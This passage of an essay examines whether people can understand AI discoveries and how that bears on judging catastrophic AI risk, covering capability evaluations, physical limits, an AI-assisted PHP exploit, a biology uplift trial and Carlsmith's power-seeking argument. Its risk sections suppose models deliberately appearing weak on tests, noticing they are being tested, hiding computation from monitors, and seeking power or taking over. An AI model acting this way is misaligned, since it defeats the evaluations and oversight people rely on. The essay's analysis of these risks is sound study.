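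Doctors do something similar with metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over about 70 years. According to the essay, scientists still don't fully understand how it works. People found it through herbal medicine, then purified it and tested it in animals and patients. That history gives doctors good reason to use it without a full explanation.

Trials showing that metformin is safe give doctors much less reason to trust a similar drug. Phenformin is closely related to metformin and lowers blood sugar in much the same way. Doctors prescribed it for years, but many countries withdrew it in the 1970s because it caused too many cases of a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Trials had to show separately that metformin was safer. A full understanding of both drugs might have let somebody predict the difference.

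Metformin shows that people can use a drug without knowing its mechanism, so the essay's further warning that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed" is too strong. People do need to know how to make the drug, what dose to give and what happened to the patients who took it. Without the mechanism, they take a bigger risk whenever they go beyond what they have tested.

A more immediate danger is that people won't have time to understand discoveries that they easily could. If a mathematician needed a month to digest each of the 372 results that OpenAI released on one day in October 2026, the whole set would take 31 years. Something similar is happening in software. Arbesman's *‘Naches’ for our Machines* quotes a programmer whose employer required staff to let AI agents write nearly all the code. After a year there was about three times as much code, and nobody could explain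 how most of it worked.

Neither example involves an idea that people cannot grasp. Even if Deutsch is right that people can understand anything given enough time, the share of knowledge that anyone actually understands could still shrink every year.

The essay's solution is a "translation layer" of AI systems built to explain discoveries rather than make them, along with new places to store and question the results. An AI that explained discoveries well could save people a lot of time. But a rule that is long because nature is complicated would still be long after translation, and a summary would have to leave something out.

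### What physicists and mathematicians want

For some scientists, results they can't understand would defeat the purpose of science. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an extract from the journalist Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, in which Krenn predicts that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

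Krenn and colleagues had made a similar point in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022). They imagined an oracle that correctly predicts every particle physics experiment, every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. They wrote that it might delight an engineer, but that scientists want more. They thought computers could already act as a kind of microscope or a source of inspiration, but that no machine yet understood science itself.

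Krenn's experience is fairly encouraging. After his program found its ten-dimensional form of entanglement, he and his co-authors "just analysed what the computer has shown to us", as he told Dharna and colleagues, and published the idea as a technique that other physicists could use. He hopes that other tools, possibly AI systems, will break harder solutions into manageable pieces.

Mathematicians have a similar concern. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. In their view, the goal is understanding, and solving a problem is only a proxy for it.

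Fermat's Last Theorem says that no cube of a positive whole number is the sum of two other such cubes, and that the same is true of all higher powers. Hardly anybody needs to know this, but mathematicians spent more than 300 years trying to prove it and developed ideas along the way that are now central to number theory. When people had to solve such problems themselves, a solution nearly always came with an idea that others could learn, but a machine can produce a solution without anybody learning the idea.

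People can still learn to understand what a machine has found. Within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers posted simpler proofs. A better proof is much easier to find when people know the statement is true and have one proof to study. But they must still want to look for one, and the declaration is partly about whether they will.

### Teaching people in steps

Been Kim, a researcher behind the AlphaZero study, is trying to make such learning easier. According to 72news.ru, Kim showed in 2018 that popular methods for interpreting neural networks didn't really explain how the networks worked. She then gave up on describing a whole network and tried to pass on at least some of what it had learned.

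Kim borrowed an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who wrote about the things a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. The grandmasters were well placed to learn AlphaZero's ideas because those ideas were only slightly beyond what they already knew. Each lesson extends what a learner can do, so a teacher might take people very far in small steps. Deutsch would expect this to work for every idea, while McGinn and Chomsky would expect some ideas to be unreachable by any steps a human could take.

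Newsroom America notes that a method that works in chess might not work in science, because science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Scientists also have to explain their methods to colleagues, not just get the right answers.

An AI that wrote clear and pleasant explanations could lead physicists to mistake enjoying an explanation for understanding the design. People can overestimate their understanding even of everyday things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write down exactly how these worked. After trying, people rated their understanding considerably lower.

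The grandmasters had to solve new puzzles without help, which is a good way to catch this. Physicists could run a similar test wherever they have a reliable simulator. For example, a physicist could read an AI's explanation of a strange gravitational-wave detector, predict what removing one of the mirrors would do, and then check the prediction in the simulator.

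## What this means for judging catastrophic risk

AI companies have to decide whether a model is safe to release before anyone knows everything it can do. They mostly test whether it can cause harm in ways they have already listed. A superintelligence might find a way that isn't on any list, so these tests can't prove that a model is harmless. But that possibility is too vague to be much use by itself, and one of the most careful arguments for worrying about AI doesn't depend on an unforeseen discovery.

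### Lower bounds

If somebody pays for lunch with a £50 note, you know they had at least £50, but they might have a million in the bank. Likewise, a test that reveals a dangerous ability puts a lower bound on what a model can do. Even a long list of known routes to harm doesn't set an upper bound.

New models keep raising these bounds. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a security firm searched for software bugs with Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, and every other leading model the firm had tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had already searched its code with several earlier Claude models, and each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the previous version's results.

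But other models had found five out of six of the firm's bugs, and overlaps like this can help estimate how much is left to find. Suppose one team finds 60 bugs in a program and a second team, working separately, finds 50, including 30 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's bugs, so it probably found about half of all the bugs, which suggests a total of 100. Together the teams found 80, so about 20 remain. Biologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

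The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same bugs, as two models trained on similar text might. It also leaves out anything that neither team would recognise as a bug, including cases of strong cognitive uncontainability.

### Evidence against "it may find something"

No observation could contradict the claim that an AI may find something nobody has thought of. If ten years pass without a nasty surprise, one could still come in the eleventh. The claim may well be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide which precautions to take or how much to spend on them.

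Carlsmith (2021) sensibly argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that people can't predict all the options open to a very capable AI and should be wary of ruling things out, but that they also shouldn't assume it will have every ability that physics allows.

The claim can be tested if it is about a particular model and field. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two such tests by OpenAI. In the first, a model has to invent new methods for prediction problems in biology, and OpenAI scores the methods separately for accuracy and novelty. OpenAI included this test because open-ended creativity might lead to threats that are hard to anticipate. In the second, two experts in pandemic science checked whether GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards removed, would come up with new biological dangers. They found it weak at this because it struggled to combine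 known concepts into anything new.

How reassuring this is depends on how often a dangerous model would get the same verdict. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that the model can invent new threats. If the experts would judge a model with that ability to be weak 30% of the time, and a model without it 95% of the time, their verdict should lower your estimate to about 7%. But if a capable model would deliberately look weak, and did so 95% of the time, your estimate should stay at 20%. A test that is good evidence about today's models can therefore be poor evidence about a superintelligence.

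### Upper bounds from physics

Energy, materials and time can limit what an AI does even if nobody can list its options. For example, a common type of encryption uses a 256-bit key, which has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible values. Even if a computer erased only one bit per guess, at the minimum energy physics allows, trying every key would take about 3.5 × 10⁵⁶ joules, as much as three trillion Suns give off in their lifetimes.

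The calculation doesn't cover an AI that steals the key or finds a flaw in the encryption. It also assumes an ordinary computer. A quantum computer would need only about 2¹²⁸ steps, and a computer that never erased anything could in theory avoid the energy requirement. So the bound applies to one way of getting the answer, and people still have to think of the others.

Bounds on materials have similar gaps. A modern smelter uses about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity to make a tonne of aluminium from its oxide, and the chemistry of the usual process sets a minimum of about 6. A factory with a 100-megawatt supply gets 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, enough to make about 170 tonnes with current smelters and at most 400 by this process. But melting scrap takes only about a twentieth as much energy as making new metal, so a factory next to a scrapyard could produce far more.

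The simplest limit is time. Each round in Molecule.one's chemistry project took eight days, and at that pace nobody could complete more than 45 successive rounds in a year.

These limits are most useful for things that have to be big, such as a fleet of robots or a chip factory. They also help with computing, because people can read a data centre's electricity meter without understanding what the AI is thinking. If the meter shows 100 megawatts and the known jobs account for 95, any hidden work is using at most 5 megawatts. This doesn't limit how good the hidden thinking is, since better software can get more out of the same chips.

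Physical bounds are much less useful when a small cause can have a large effect. The energy in a match doesn't limit the size of a forest fire, because nearly all the fire's energy comes from the trees. Using a stolen password or sending a persuasive message also takes very little energy, and the harm depends on what it gives access to.

### Experiments that other people may notice

If a dangerous discovery needs laboratory work, somebody may notice the work before it succeeds. Carlsmith points out that scientific research and manufacturing can require a lot of visible infrastructure. If Drexler was right that molecular machines would take several stages of engineering, each stage would give people another chance to notice.

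AI systems still need laboratories for much of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that can design new proteins using only reasoning and code. For the designs that were tested, specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, and laboratory tests were still needed to show whether the proteins stuck to their targets.

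The Manhattan Project shows how outsiders can detect secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. After the Trinity test in 1945, Kodak customers complained of fogged film. A physicist at the company traced the problem to radioactive packaging from a mill in Indiana, more than a thousand miles from the explosion.

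But the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most of them never knew what it was for. After people in New Mexico saw the flash of the Trinity test, the army announced that an ammunition store had blown up. People can notice an experiment and still accept a false explanation of it. A small experiment may not need a cover story, because many laboratories use the same equipment for harmless research. Carlsmith adds that an AI might eventually be able to work in the open, with people's support.

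The need for experiments therefore gives people time and something to look for. This protects them only if somebody is looking and understands what they see, and in some fields the experiments give observers almost nothing to notice.

### The PHP flaws

Software is the clearest example of a field where testing is fast, cheap and private. On 21 October 2026 the PHP Foundation rushed out a fix for two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In some set-ups, the flaws could let an attacker take control of a server.

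Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that when PHP runs out of memory, it stops its current work and goes straight to cleaning up. This can leave half-built data, which the clean-up code then treats as complete.

Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that people raised the possibility of this kind of weakness as early as 2004, but researchers couldn't produce a working attack. In 2024 a French security firm spent two months examining PHP's most critical parts. PHP Architect's *PHP Security in 2025* (2025) notes that a comprehensive audit would have taken years. The PHP team had known about the underlying issue for two years without alarm. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, relaying WIRED's reporting, says people had judged some of the problems too complex to exploit.

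Researchers at the security company Calif found a way to exploit the flaws in August 2026, with help from one of OpenAI's models. According to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, a human decided where to look and built on the bug from 2004. OpenAI and the company Wiz later found the same flaws independently, also with AI. A Wiz researcher said that nobody had dealt with the bug because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one".

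So the weakness was already on the list, but people had marked it as harmless because they judged it too complex for the attackers they expected. Adding items to the list doesn't correct this kind of mistake, so somebody has to review the old ones each time the models improve.

Anyone can download PHP and crash a private copy of it as often as they like, without a laboratory or a supplier. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* describes a test in which a researcher gave five AI models a working attack and asked them to adapt it to an isolated copy of the software that runs Wikipedia. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. Three models that anybody can download all failed, one of them after more than 20 hours. (Adapting a known attack is easier than finding it, so these times don't show how long the discovery took.)

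The signs that appeared before the announcement came from attackers rather than from testing. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempted attacks four days before the flaws became public. After that, the attempts rose into the millions. Yet three weeks after the fix, ITPro knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Hacktron's explanation is that the attack is real and reliable but has to be adapted to each target, which takes a skilled person or a very good AI.

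The PHP case is therefore strong evidence that AI can help turn a neglected weakness into a working attack without anyone outside noticing, but much weaker evidence that this leads to disaster. Defenders can use the same tests, and in this case they found and fixed the flaws before most attackers could use them. Defenders can also use proof. Sundararajan reports that a team at Anthropic applied formal verification to more than 100 widely used software libraries and found bugs that trillions of test runs had missed.

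### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology is harder to test privately, and it is also harder to measure how much AI helps with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this so far. It gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of standard tasks, such as growing cells, which need skills that somebody could misuse. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the best AI models of the time as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks or which materials to choose.

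Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI did seem to help with parts of the work. 69% of those with AI grew cells successfully, against 55% of those without it, although a difference that large could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

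AI helped people much more when they worked only on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A model can evidently be much better at answering questions about laboratory work than at helping a beginner do it.

Experts and skilled forecasters had also overestimated how well the novices would do, predicting that 27% of those with AI and 12% of those without would finish the core tasks. Surprises can therefore be reassuring too, since practical work often has difficulties that nobody foresaw.

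However, so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, raising it about two and a half times, or anything in between. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They tested whether AI helped beginners with known procedures, so the trial couldn't have shown whether an AI could discover something new, or what an expert could do with one.

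The results of Hong and colleagues' trial were also out of date when they appeared in February 2026. The trial had ended in August 2025, and by February stronger models were available. Companies don't leave time for a trial like this before a release. The laboratory part alone took eight weeks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one outside group of testers, which got access to the model on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later.

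### Whether tests would catch a step change

SecureBio found no distinct step change in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2, judging that it had not crossed the higher of two thresholds. The lower threshold covers help with known biological or chemical weapons, and the higher one covers help with new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version sets out the same two thresholds.

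Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that judgment but doubts that the method would detect a step change in advance. In one of Anthropic's exercises, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz calls this a modest improvement and expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses.

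Steady progress can produce a sudden jump in success when a project has many stages that all have to work. If a model gets each of ten stages right 70% of the time, the whole project succeeds about 3% of the time. The success rate rises to 11% at 80% per stage, and to 35% at 90%. A tester who sees only whether whole projects succeed would notice very little at first. One who measures every stage could predict the jump early, but only for projects whose stages people already know.

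Mowshowitz also asks what result would have led Anthropic to decide that the model had crossed the threshold. Unless someone specifies that result beforehand, no result could contradict the claim "not dangerous yet", just as none could contradict "it may find something".

Another problem is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects tests to become more misleading over time.

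The tests are still useful. OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 "Critical", its highest level, for cybersecurity, and added stronger safeguards. A model that does something dangerous in a test has shown that it can, even if it knew it was being tested. Results that show no danger need more caution. One remedy is to act well before the danger point, but that means restricting some harmless models, so companies in a race have a reason to avoid it.

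### Risk from known methods

Carlsmith's argument for taking AI risk seriously has six premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The percentages are his rough guesses from 2021.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% |
| People have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% |
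| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems do seek power, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. (Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% a year later.)

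None of the premises in Carlsmith's argument mentions an unforeseen discovery. The argument doesn't require AI systems to be better than people at everything or to suddenly start improving themselves. People already use most of the routes to power that Carlsmith describes, such as making money, breaking into computers, hiring workers and influencing politics. Carlsmith also lists new technology, but notes that developing it could take a lot of time and physical experiments.

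An AI could be dangerous even with old methods because it could use them far more often than people can. Suppose a trick works on one person in a thousand. A con artist who tries it on 20 people a day succeeds about once every 50 days. A million copies of an AI working at the same pace would succeed about 20,000 times a day. They wouldn't have to predict how any particular person would react, which may be impossible, because they would only need the trick to work at the same average rate.

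Amodei describes a similar danger in *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*. He imagines 50 million people appearing in one country, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. He thinks they would have a good chance of taking over the world if they chose to, although the speed of the physical world might limit them.

People can defend themselves against known methods. Banks would notice 20,000 frauds a day, newspapers would warn their readers, and the trick would soon stop working. Carlsmith accepts much of this. An AI that beats the best individuals may still lose to large organisations with good technology, including other AI systems, and early failures could lead to new laws or recalls. But Carlsmith doesn't think warnings are always enough. Governments have known about climate change for decades without solving it, and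 a more capable AI would be better at avoiding behaviour that would warn people.

Amodei objects to a different part of such arguments, the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power. He thinks this claim relies on hidden assumptions, especially that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. In his experience, models are much stranger and more varied than that. He still thinks they could become dangerous for many possible reasons, but he doesn't think theory alone shows that this is likely. His objection applies mainly to Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, and it would be just as strong if AI never discovered anything surprising.

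Unforeseen discoveries matter most for the fifth premise, because they could help an AI get past human defences. Even if they made that premise certain, Carlsmith's original total would rise only from 5% to about 13%. Such discoveries might also affect other premises, for instance by giving people more reason to use the systems. But on these numbers, we would learn more about how worried to be by finding out whether people can build AI that doesn't seek power than by settling what a superintelligence might discover.
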